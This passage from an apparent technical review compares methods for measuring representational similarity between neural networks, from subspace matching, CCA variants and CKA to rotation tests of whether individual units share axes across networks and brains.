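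The algorithm for computing the maximum match starts with all the units of both layers. It removes every unit of the first network that the second network's remaining units can't reproduce to within ε, then does the same with the roles reversed, and repeats both steps until neither removes any units. It never removes a unit that belongs to a match, because if all the other network's remaining units together can't reproduce a unit, fewer of them can't either.

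For example, let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be activation vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Network A has units f₁ and f₂, and network B has units f₁ and f₃. B can't reproduce f₂, so f₂ is removed. A now has only f₁ and can't reproduce f₃, so f₃ is removed too. Two of the four units remain, the f₁ in each network, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

### Simple matches

The maximum match gives the number of matched units but doesn't show how they correspond. To describe the correspondence, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as one that isn't a union of smaller matches, and they prove that every match is a union of simple ones. Many simple matches with one unit on each side would mean that the networks share individual units. If the only simple matches are large, the networks may share a subspace, but they divide it among their units differently.

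Suppose network A has two units with activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network B has two with (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two units with vector (1, 0) form a simple match. Expressing A's (0, 1) in terms of B's vectors requires both of them, since (0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0). The smallest match that contains A's second unit therefore includes all four units. This match is also simple, even though it contains the smaller one.

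An algorithm can find a simple match that contains a particular unit by starting with the maximum match and trying to delete the other units one at a time. After each deletion, it computes the maximum match of the remaining units and keeps this smaller match if it still contains the chosen unit. For approximate matches, the number of simple matches can grow exponentially with the number of units, so in their experiments Wang and colleagues ran a randomised version of the search several times from each unit and pooled the results instead of listing every simple match.

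### Near-zero matches in VGG and ResNet

Wang and colleagues tested two convolutional network designs, VGG and ResNet. They trained most of the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and also trained VGG16 on ImageNet. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 91.10% for VGG11 to 95.33% for ResNet34. In each experiment they trained five networks from different seeds and averaged the score over all pairs. The scores varied little between pairs, so unlike the detailed results for Net1 and Net2, these results don't depend on one pair of seeds.

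In most convolutional layers the maximum match contained very few units, and in the deeper networks almost none. Scores were higher near the input, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the simplicity of early units, which have few weights and so are confined to a low-dimensional space. On CIFAR-10, scores were sometimes high near the output too. The researchers argue that two accurate networks must produce similar outputs, which requires the layers just before the output to agree.

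Few of the matches near the input and output were between small groups of units. In a layer close to the output, with ε at 0.152, the maximum match contained 118 of one network's units, and the simple matches had sizes between about 85 and 110. In a layer close to the input, with ε at 0.3, the maximum match contained 44 units, and again few of the simple matches were small. Wang and colleagues conclude that almost no single unit or small set of units learns a similar representation in both networks.

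They also found some similarity between untrained networks, which they attributed to the random weights coming from the same distribution. A non-zero score therefore does not prove that two networks learned the same features. A trained and an untrained network matched much less well.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues found small groups of units that predict one another, while Wang and colleagues found almost none. Most of the difference comes from how much error, ε, a prediction is allowed. Li and colleagues counted a correlation of 0.5 as a reasonable partner, which corresponds to an ε of 0.87. Their sparse mapping of conv1 leaves nearly half the variance unexplained, so a typical prediction would qualify only at an ε of about 0.7. In conv2 it would need almost 0.9. Wang and colleagues base their conclusions on much smaller values. A NIPS reviewer of their paper,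 *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), noted that high similarity between lower layers appeared only at ε = 0.5, and asked how to interpret that number. A prediction at this limit still explains 75% of a unit's squared activation, which many researchers would consider a good match.

A sparse mapping may use only a few units, whereas an ε-match may use a whole layer, which makes it easier to reproduce any one unit. But an ε-match has to work in both directions, while Li's mapping predicts Net2 from Net1 without testing the reverse. If three Net1 units predict a Net2 unit well but Net2 can't reproduce those three, they drop out of the ε-match, and the Net2 unit may then drop out too.

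Both studies compare units position by position using values after the ReLU, but Li and colleagues subtract each unit's average, while Wang and colleagues use the raw outputs. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, raw vectors point in partly similar directions even when the units are unrelated. For two independent units whose values before the ReLU are normally distributed around zero, the cosine is about 0.32. Using raw outputs therefore makes an ε-match slightly easier to achieve, so it can't explain the low scores.

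Counting whole units does lower the scores. In the example with f₁, f₂ and f₃, suppose network A's units are instead (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Network A still spans the same plane and shares the direction f₁ with network B. But B can reproduce only half the squared length of each of A's units, so at any ε below 0.71 both of A's units are excluded from the match, B's units are then excluded too, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, states that mixing a layer's units by an invertible linear map leaves the score unchanged. This is true of exact matches between entire layers, but the example shows that it is not true of partial matches.

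Wang and colleagues ask whether their result means that the networks learn different representations or that subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argues for the second explanation because two layers with no match can still span isomorphic subspaces, meaning subspaces with the same algebraic structure. But isomorphism is too weak a test of similarity, since any two subspaces of the same dimension are isomorphic. A layer that detects dogs and a layer that detects clouds could pass it.

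The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that units correspond most closely in the convolutional layers near the input and much less closely in the middle layers. Wang's result for the middle layers is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on training a mapping layer. It supports the conclusion that most units there can't be reproduced closely from the same layer of another network. Li's claim that small groups of units correspond holds for the first layer if one counts predictions that leave about half the variance unexplained.

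Neither study shows that the middle layers have little in common. The NIPS reviewer who questions the choice of ε also points out that the method would miss a direction shared by two layers if every unit contributed a little to it and no smaller groups matched. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can find such a direction because it looks for the weighted sums of all the units in each layer that correlate most strongly.

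## Comparing whole layers and the directions in them

CCA starts from two tables of activations. X has one row per image and one column per unit of the first network's layer, and Y has the same rows and one column per unit of the second's. After subtracting each column's average, one looks for weights w and v that make two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv).

One then looks for a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues this way until the smaller layer has no directions left. This gives a list of correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂, and so on.

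Mixing the units of either layer by any invertible linear map leaves the list unchanged. That seems reasonable for a network, since the next layer's weights could undo the mixing. But it means a direction along which the layer barely varies counts as much as one that accounts for most of its variation.

### Two refinements of canonical correlation

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) adds a step before canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It applies a singular value decomposition to each layer's activations and keeps enough of the highest-variance directions to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on those directions and averages the correlations. In a demonstration on two small networks, the most active units looked quite different, but the top SVCCA directions were almost identical.

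On CIFAR-10, restricting a layer of 512 units to its first 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the full accuracy. Raghu and colleagues then kept 100 units, chosen for their importance to the first 20 directions, and could not match the accuracy of those 20 directions. They infer that each direction is spread over five or more units on average. This doesn't establish that the features themselves are spread out. If two layers had identical, independent units, every correlation would be 1, and CCA could return any set of mixtures of those units as its top directions.

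Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one. They had compared a layer during training with its final state, and many of the correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had settled. Those directions were probably noise, and a plain average lets them drag the score down. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

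Σ αᵢ ρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ holds the values of the i-th CCA direction on all the images, and xⱼ is the activation vector of unit j in the first layer. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the units' activations.

Morcos and colleagues used this score to compare five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In early layers, all ten networks were about equally similar to one another. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled one another much more than the memorising networks did, though they were still far from identical. The memorising networks were no closer to one another than to the networks trained on true labels. Early layers therefore seem to converge whatever the labels are, while later layers converge only when the network can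 learn a general pattern from the labels.

### Similarity tables and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching directions altogether. Neuroscientists use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species, whose cells have no common numbering. It correlates the image-by-image tables from the opening section, here filled with differences instead of similarities:

RSA = corr(D_A(i, j), D_B(i, j)) over all pairs of images i and j.

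D_A(i, j) might be the ordinary distance between network A's responses to images i and j.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the same idea with a different measure of similarity. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. In linear CKA, the similarity of two images is the dot product of their responses, so the tables are XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and the score is the cosine between them. One can get the same number from the units:

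CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other (apart from a constant that cancels). It makes no difference whether a few pairs of units supply that total or all of them supply a little.

The next table shows which changes to a layer do not affect each score. The entries for the CCA family, regression and CKA come from Kornblith and colleagues.

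| Score | Reordering units | Rotating the layer | Rescaling the whole layer | Any invertible mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | unchanged | changes | unchanged | changes |
| RSA with ordinary distances | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged if it keeps the same directions |
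| PWCCA | unchanged | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Regression R² | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged for the predicting layer only |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

PWCCA changes under rotation because its weights depend on individual units. RSA can also change if it measures dissimilarity as 1 minus the correlation across units. This correlation subtracts each image's average over the units, which singles out one direction.

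Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore rotations but not every invertible mixing of a layer's units. They note that a layer with at least as many units as there are images can generally reproduce any list of values, even a random one, as a weighted sum of its units. Any score that ignores all invertible mixing therefore gives the same result for every such layer. They also point out that training depends on scale, and that networks trained from different seeds have similar directions of large variance, which CCA treats the same as directions of small variance.

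### A perfect score without matching units

The rotated pair from the opening section shows what a comparison loses by ignoring rotations. Network A has two independent units, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. Network B has units y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

The covariance between x₂ and y₂ is −1/√2, and the other three covariances between the networks are 1/√2. The square of each is 1/2, and the four squares add up to 2, which is the numerator of linear CKA. Within each network, the covariance table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √2. The denominator is the product of the two sizes, √2 × √2 = 2, so linear CKA is 1. Regression also gives an R² of 1, because x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and x₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2. But no unit in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in B.

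The gap grows with the number of units. For 256 independent units of equal variance, a rotation can give every unit of A a correlation of exactly 1/16 (about 0.06) in absolute value with every unit of B. CKA is still 1, so a high layer score doesn't show that units match.

A low score also doesn't show that the units fail to match. Suppose B's units are 10x₁ and x₂. Each has a perfect counterpart in A, but the numerator is now 100 + 1 = 101 and the denominator is √2 × √10,001, or about 141.4, so CKA drops to 0.71. As the opening section showed, rescaling a unit this way need not change a ReLU network's output. Replacing x₁ with a hundred copies that split its outgoing weight between them lowers CKA by the same amount. *Contravariance Theory* makes the general point that unequal scaling, duplication and redundant features all affect linear CKA and raw RSA, so even exact alignment between two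 networks doesn't guarantee a high score.

### Finding the corresponding layer

CKA became popular largely because of a test in the 2019 paper. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they checked which layer of another copy had the highest score. With a sensible measure, this should be the layer at the same position, which guessing would get right about one time in ten.

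Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for regression and 11.1% for PWCCA. Averaging the correlations gave 9.9% for SVCCA and 1.4% for plain CCA, while averaging their squares gave 15.1% and 10.6%. Omitting CKA's normalising denominator reduced its accuracy to 22.2%.

CCA can still work on some networks. When Kornblith's group repeated the test on Transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every similarity measure beat chance, and one version of CCA was among the best. The test is also quite lenient about what counts as similar. The right layer only has to score higher than the wrong ones, and a randomly rotated copy of a network would get a perfect result.

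### Where CKA misleads

CKA gives most weight to the directions along which a layer varies most, because it depends on the squares of the variances. Suppose two layers share one direction with variance 10, and each has 20 more directions with variance 1, unrelated to anything in the other layer. The layers share only one of their 21 directions and a third of their variance, but their CKA is 100/120, or 0.83.

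Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in trained CIFAR-10 networks. The last layer before the output has 64 units, but the shared subspace had only about ten dimensions, one for each category.

CKA also comes out too high when there are few images. For two layers of d units containing only independent noise, its value on n images is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.5 with as many units as images and 0.89 with eight times as many units. Real layers usually vary along far fewer directions than they have units, so the inflation is smaller, but it can still reverse a conclusion. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, found that adding noise or shuffling the pairing between the two sets of responses raised uncorrected CKA.

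*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies a bias correction to CKA for both biological and artificial networks. The correction replaces each of the three quantities in the CKA formula with an unbiased estimate. The ratio of these estimates is still biased, though, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA can exist. They propose a related distance that has an unbiased estimator.

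This casts some doubt on the earlier finding, from both Morcos's group and Kornblith's, that wider networks are more similar to one another. Kornblith's CKA values approach 1 as width grows, but some of that rise could come from width alone. Morcos and colleagues guarded against this by comparing a random 128 channels from each network, whatever its width, so the effect is probably at least partly real.

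As with single units, the choice of images affects the comparison, so two models that look alike on one dataset may look less alike on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that how consistent such comparisons are across datasets depends mainly on the models' training objectives, and less on their architecture or size.

### Scoring one direction at a time

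A single number for a layer can't show which of its directions recur. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, therefore scored a layer's principal components, which are its directions of variance in order of size, one at a time. They used linear regression to predict a component d from the activations of another network, measured the accuracy r on images left out of the fit, and averaged over the m other networks:

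universality(d) = (r_d,1 + r_d,2 + … + r_d,m) / m.

A component scores close to 1 if every other network can predict it, and close to 0 if it is unique to its own network.

They applied this to three sets of trained networks:

- 20 copies of ResNet-18 from different seeds, with 36,596 components
- 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet, with 149,743 components
- nine copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks, such as classification, detecting rotations and solving jigsaws, with 43,132 components

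The distributions of scores were surprisingly similar for networks that differed only in their seed and networks with different architectures. In each set, most components scored near 0 and a small minority scored very high. Highly universal components appeared at every depth sampled.

A high score doesn't prove that training produced the component. Chen and Bonner also found universal components in 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18, because natural photographs have regularities that survive even random filters. Eight people had viewed 872 of the photographs in a scanner, but their brain activity predicted the universal components of trained networks much better than those of untrained ones. Reducing each trained network to fewer than ten of its most universal components had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

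Because the score uses regression, it doesn't measure whether any unit corresponds to the component. Both networks in the rotation example would score 1 on every component. Chen and Bonner repeated the analysis with a one-to-one mapping instead of regression and found the same pattern, so it is less likely to be a result of flexible fitting.

### What the shared dimensions contain

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what models have in common. They took 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories. For each model they built a table S of similarities between photographs from the second-to-last layer, and approximated it as

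S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension. It is a list of how strongly each photograph belongs to something, such as animals or a certain texture, and not a direction in the layer itself.

They then paired the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model, using the Hungarian algorithm on squared cosines. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. The 8,100 scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating the procedure on a single model gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of the achievable score.

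Online raters looked at the top photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal, 80% showed a shared object or concept, sometimes along with a shared appearance. The choice of photographs may have contributed to this result, since a collection with a dozen examples of every category makes it easier for dimensions that represent categories to match across models. The ranking largely held up on ObjectNet, a set of cluttered scenes (rank correlation 0.81), but ObjectNet also consists of photographs of objects.

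None of architecture, objective, training data, size or accuracy explained which dimensions were universal. The unshared dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity table as the universal ones did. Untrained networks scored near zero, unlike in Chen and Bonner's study, perhaps because Mahner's group used only a late layer and a stricter kind of matching.

### Comparing the weights

All these scores compare activations. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the learned weights of convolutional networks instead. If wⱼ lists the incoming weights of unit j in a layer of m units, one can summarise the layer by

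C = (1/m) Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ.

Reordering the layer's own units does not change C, but reordering its inputs does. The inputs are the units of the layer below, which each network numbers differently, so one must align the inputs of two networks before comparing their tables. Guth and Ménard also separate the spatial pattern of the weights from the way the weights combine channels.

In a range of layers of VGG-type networks, the eigenvectors of these aligned tables appeared to be the same for different datasets of natural images. Each eigenvector is a pattern of incoming weights, and the layer uses the patterns with large eigenvalues most. Guth and Ménard suggest that this similarity explains why a network trained on one set of photographs adapts easily to another. C provides useful evidence from the weights, but it has the same limitation as CKA. Rotating the layer's units among themselves leaves C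 unchanged, so two layers can share all its eigenvectors and still have no unit in common.

### Whether vision models converge on one geometry

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one is trained on images and another on text. They reason that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are better able to find a good one, and that networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

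Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by finding each photograph's nearest neighbours in two models and measuring how many the models share. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using images and their captions. Agreement rose with the language model's ability and reached 0.16 out of 1. This means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours they each found among 1,024 image-caption pairs, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this agreement is strong or weak.

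Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of the trend comes from the size of the models. Wider layers inflate scores such as CKA, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to choose from. To correct for both, they shuffled the images, repeated the entire search for the best pair, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data gave. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which images are close to which, but not on the overall geometry. They did not rerun the comparison of 78 vision models, which had measured shared neighbours.

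*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that convergence is only local. It finds that agreement about which images are related extends across the whole set, while agreement about how far apart they are is much weaker at every scale.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that one can't assess the claim until its supporters state which transformations count as leaving a representation the same. If they allow any invertible mixing, convergence is nearly guaranteed when there are few images. If they require all distances to agree, models of different widths will generally fail. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus about what models are converging to, and that the test images must explain some of the agreement. A philosophical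 critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), objects that similar internal structure doesn't by itself show that two models represent the same reality.

Evidence from vision models alone suggests that they partly converge. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared four large models by checking whether an image's nearest neighbour in one is also near it in another. Layers at similar relative depths generally agreed best, but the last layers of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, were hard to predict from any of the other models. The two classifiers had largely discarded colour, edges and texture by their late layers, whereas DINOv2 and a model trained to predict pixels had kept them.

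Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, compared 21 image classifiers after rotating their representations into one shared space. When they took an image's position in one model and looked for the nearest of 5,000 images in another, they found the same image 64% to 87% of the time. But the models' values along a single shared dimension correlated at only 0.35 to 0.53 on average. That average counts every dimension equally, including ones that hardly vary, so it may understate the agreement on the important ones.

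*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides the most direct support for Huh's group, through an intervention. It studies the directions inside a model that most increase its tendency to produce a given word or category. A single rotation mostly aligns these directions across vision and language models. Taking a word's direction from a text-only model, rotating it, and adding it to a vision–language model's activations for one region of an image changes which object that model reports there. The models therefore share directions that affect their output, but because matching them requires a rotation, those directions need not lie along the same units, or along any units.

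## Testing whether the unit axes themselves are shared

A score that rotation doesn't change can't show whether two networks have the same units. Researchers test this by comparing the same two layers under several kinds of mapping and measuring how much agreement drops when rotations are no longer allowed.

### Three mappings and a random rotation

The loosest mapping is linear regression, which predicts each unit of one layer from any weighted sum of the other layer's units. Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter. It may only rotate or reflect the whole layer, and it looks for

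min ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q,

where X and Y are the two tables of activations, centred and scaled to the same overall size. The best Q comes directly from a singular value decomposition: if XᵀY = USVᵀ, then Q = VUᵀ. One-to-one matching is the strictest, because it allows only those Q that reorder the units. The score in each case is the correlation between the mapped layer and the other one. Procrustes, like regression, gives the rotated pair of units in the previous section a perfect score.

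The rotation test estimates a chance level for one-to-one matching by applying a random rotation to one network's layer and matching the units again. The rotation preserves every distance between images, so the regression and Procrustes scores stay the same. The one-to-one score should fall if the networks share axes, and stay about the same if single units are no more special than other directions.

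The rotated score is a stricter chance level than the score from shuffled photographs, because rotation changes only the layer's axes and keeps everything else it shares with the other network. If two networks had the same 256 independent units of equal variance, randomly rotating one of them would leave a matching score below 0.2. But if most units in a layer rise and fall with the contrast of the image, most mixtures of them do too, so the rotated score can be quite high.

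### Why a ReLU makes some axes special

Without a nonlinear function, the next layer's weights could undo any rotation. A ReLU prevents this because it acts on each coordinate separately. It turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The ReLU no longer sets the negative value to zero, so the network computes a different function.

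Kapoor and colleagues give a related argument for why two ReLU networks might have the same axes. Suppose one network's activations are a rotation of the other's. Both sets must be non-negative. If the activations fill the whole non-negative region, the rotation matrix can't contain a negative entry. Its columns must also be at right angles, and two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they never have a non-zero entry in the same row. Each row and column therefore contains a single 1, so the rotation only reorders the units. The argument depends on the activations filling the region. For example, two units that always take values near 1 could be rotated by ten degrees without either becoming negative.

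Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether retraining can compensate for a change in a network's axes. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the first layer's values before the ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when they froze layers with random weights, and it fell more in later layers. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) instead changes the activation function so that it acts along different directions, and finds that activations cluster around those directions after training.

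Both experiments show that the axes matter within a network, but not that a network trained from a different seed will have the same features on its axes.

### Soft matching for layers of unequal width

One-to-one matching needs two layers with the same number of units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extend it to unequal layers by treating it as a transport problem. Each of the Nₓ units in the first layer is a warehouse that holds 1/Nₓ of the total stock, and each of the Nᵧ units in the second needs 1/Nᵧ. The cost of moving stock from unit i to unit j is the squared distance between their activation vectors, xᵢ and yⱼ. The soft matching distance is

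d(X, Y) = √( min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ),

where Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the amount moved from i to j, each row of P sums to 1/Nₓ and each column to 1/Nᵧ. With centred activation vectors of length 1, the plan that minimises this distance also maximises the soft matching score Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Take a layer with two units and a layer with three, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
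| A2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A1 and A2 each have a weight of 1/2 to send, and each B unit needs 1/3. The best plan sends 1/3 from A1 to B1 and A1's remaining 1/6 to B2. A2 sends 1/3 to B3 and its remaining 1/6 to B2, although A2 and B2 correlate at only 0.2. The score is 0.9/3 + 0.8/6 + 0.2/6 + 0.7/3 = 0.70, whereas semi-matching would give 0.80 from either side. The soft-matching score is lower because the first feature takes up half of A's units but two-thirds of B's. Soft matching therefore measures both whether the networks have the same features and whether each feature takes up the same share of units in both.

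When two layers are equally wide, splitting a unit's weight among several partners never improves the match, so an ordinary one-to-one matching is optimal. The soft matching distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so two layers with nothing in common cannot both match a third perfectly, as they can under semi-matching. Suppose layers X and Y each have three units, with none in common, and Z contains all six. Semi-matching scores X and Y at 1 against Z and 0 against each other. Soft matching scores each of them at 0.5 against Z.

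Khosla and Williams ran a gradual version of the rotation test using the soft matching score. They applied a fraction of a random rotation Q, written Q^α, with α going from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). They compared ResNet20 networks from different seeds, ResNet20 with VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. In each comparison, for both an early and a late layer, the match was best in the original axes and got steadily worse as α rose. The axes are therefore more alike than they would be by chance, even across designs and datasets, though the researchers note that the axes are "obviously not identical".

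### Agreement by depth

Kapoor and colleagues ran the comparison on larger networks. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 from different seeds, on ImageNet for 80 epochs (passes through the training images) and on CIFAR-100 for 100. They compared each layer with the same layer in the other network of the pair, and every layer of one architecture with every layer of another. They kept only the central value of each activation map, which requires much less computation but may understate the match between units whose patterns are slightly shifted. They fitted each mapping on part of the images and scored it on the rest.

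All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Procrustes scored nearly as high as regression, which also allows stretching and shearing, so the networks differ mostly by a rotation. One-to-one matching scored clearly lower. Kapoor and colleagues write that alignment in the deeper layers stays above 0.5, but this can't always hold for one-to-one matching, whose lowest scores are between 0.20 and 0.29.

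Untrained networks scored lower than trained ones on every measure. Training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half. Untrained networks therefore had about 40% of the trained score in their early layers, but only about 17% in their later ones.

The next table gives the results of the rotation test. Each range runs from the lowest layer to the highest.

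| Network | ImageNet, original axes | ImageNet, rotated | Advantage of original axes, ImageNet | Advantage, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% | 2% to 35% |

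Kapoor and colleagues describe the ResNet18 results as drops of 10% to 202%. A positive score can't drop by more than 100%, so the percentages must be relative to the rotated score. In the layer with the largest effect, the original axes match about three times as well as random ones. The effect is much smaller on CIFAR-100, and in at least one layer of ResNet50 the rotated axes match slightly better.

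The rotated scores also show that much of an ordinary matching score does not depend on the unit axes. ResNet50's best layer scores 0.79 on ImageNet, but one layer still scores 0.74 after rotation mixes its units.

The result also holds for networks trained without category labels. Kapoor and colleagues trained two ResNet50 networks with MoCo, a method that teaches a network to recognise when two images are altered versions of the same photograph. Rotation lowered the networks' average matching score by 15%.

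Beating random axes is a weak test, so it also helps to measure how close the units come to the best possible axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) estimate this by training a rotation to maximise the matching score. Across twelve language models, the average match between models was 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 in random ones, and the best rotation scored far higher than either. They note that earlier work by Khosla's group found convolutional networks much closer to their optimum.

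### Training time and unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues also repeated the Procrustes comparison after each of the first ten epochs. Most of the agreement appeared within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. In the first convolutional layers, agreement barely changed with training and sometimes fell slightly. Comparing each checkpoint with a fully trained network gave the same result, so the networks were not just passing through similar intermediate stages. Kapoor and colleagues infer that most of the convergence comes from the shared images and architecture, and little from the final solution to the task.

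This conclusion is limited because one epoch of ImageNet is a lot of training (more than a million photographs), and the study doesn't establish when within that epoch the networks converge. Procrustes also doesn't take the axes into account, so the result concerns only geometry and doesn't show when the units line up.

Evidence from language models suggests that agreement up to rotation and alignment of individual axes can develop at different times in training. In the Pythia models, Kapoor and colleagues found that Procrustes agreement peaks after about 8 to 10 billion training tokens. De Varda and colleagues found that the advantage of Pythia's original axes over random ones grows mostly after about 60 billion tokens. This advantage is tiny, though, with the difference in correlation rising from about 0.003 to 0.014.

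Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agreement holds on unfamiliar images, using 17 altered image sets that included sketches, silhouettes, false colours, added noise, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. In early layers, networks trained from different seeds agreed about as well on these as on ordinary photographs. In later layers they agreed less, and their agreement on an image set correlated strongly with their accuracy on it. In early layers this correlation was weak. Late units that appear to match may therefore match only on the kind of images both networks were trained on. This test also used Procrustes, so it may underestimate how far individual units diverge.

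### When untrained networks match better

Brown and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion from one-to-one matching alone. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, at up to 32 times the standard width. If wide networks converged to the same set of units, the match score should approach 1 as width grows, but it stayed nearly constant. Except in the narrowest networks, untrained pairs matched better than trained pairs.

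This seems to contradict Kapoor's finding that training raises all three scores. Some of the difference may arise because the studies used different images and designs, and because Brown and colleagues averaged over all layers. More importantly, Brown's comparison had no rotated control. An untrained network's units probably respond to a few simple properties such as brightness and contrast, so nearly any unit or mixture of units would have a match in another untrained network. A high score for untrained networks would then be weak evidence of shared axes. The lack of improvement with width is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the idea that larger networks converge on one best set of units.

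Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from a new seed. This made the units in the two networks' later layers match much better, both in ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, and in vision transformers. So the units a layer learns depend partly on which units the earlier layers happened to learn.

### Privileged axes in brains

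Neuroscientists ask a similar question about cells, and some of the same researchers have applied these tests to the brain. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that axes are consistent between people, between networks with different designs and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also claim that these axes have advantages including fewer active neurons, less wiring and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

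Kapoor and colleagues compared four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs in a scanner. Soft matching of voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner can distinguish) did almost as well as Procrustes, so allowing rotations added little. However, a voxel pools many neurons, and in early visual areas its position determines which part of the image it responds to. Two people's voxels could therefore match even if their individual neurons did not.

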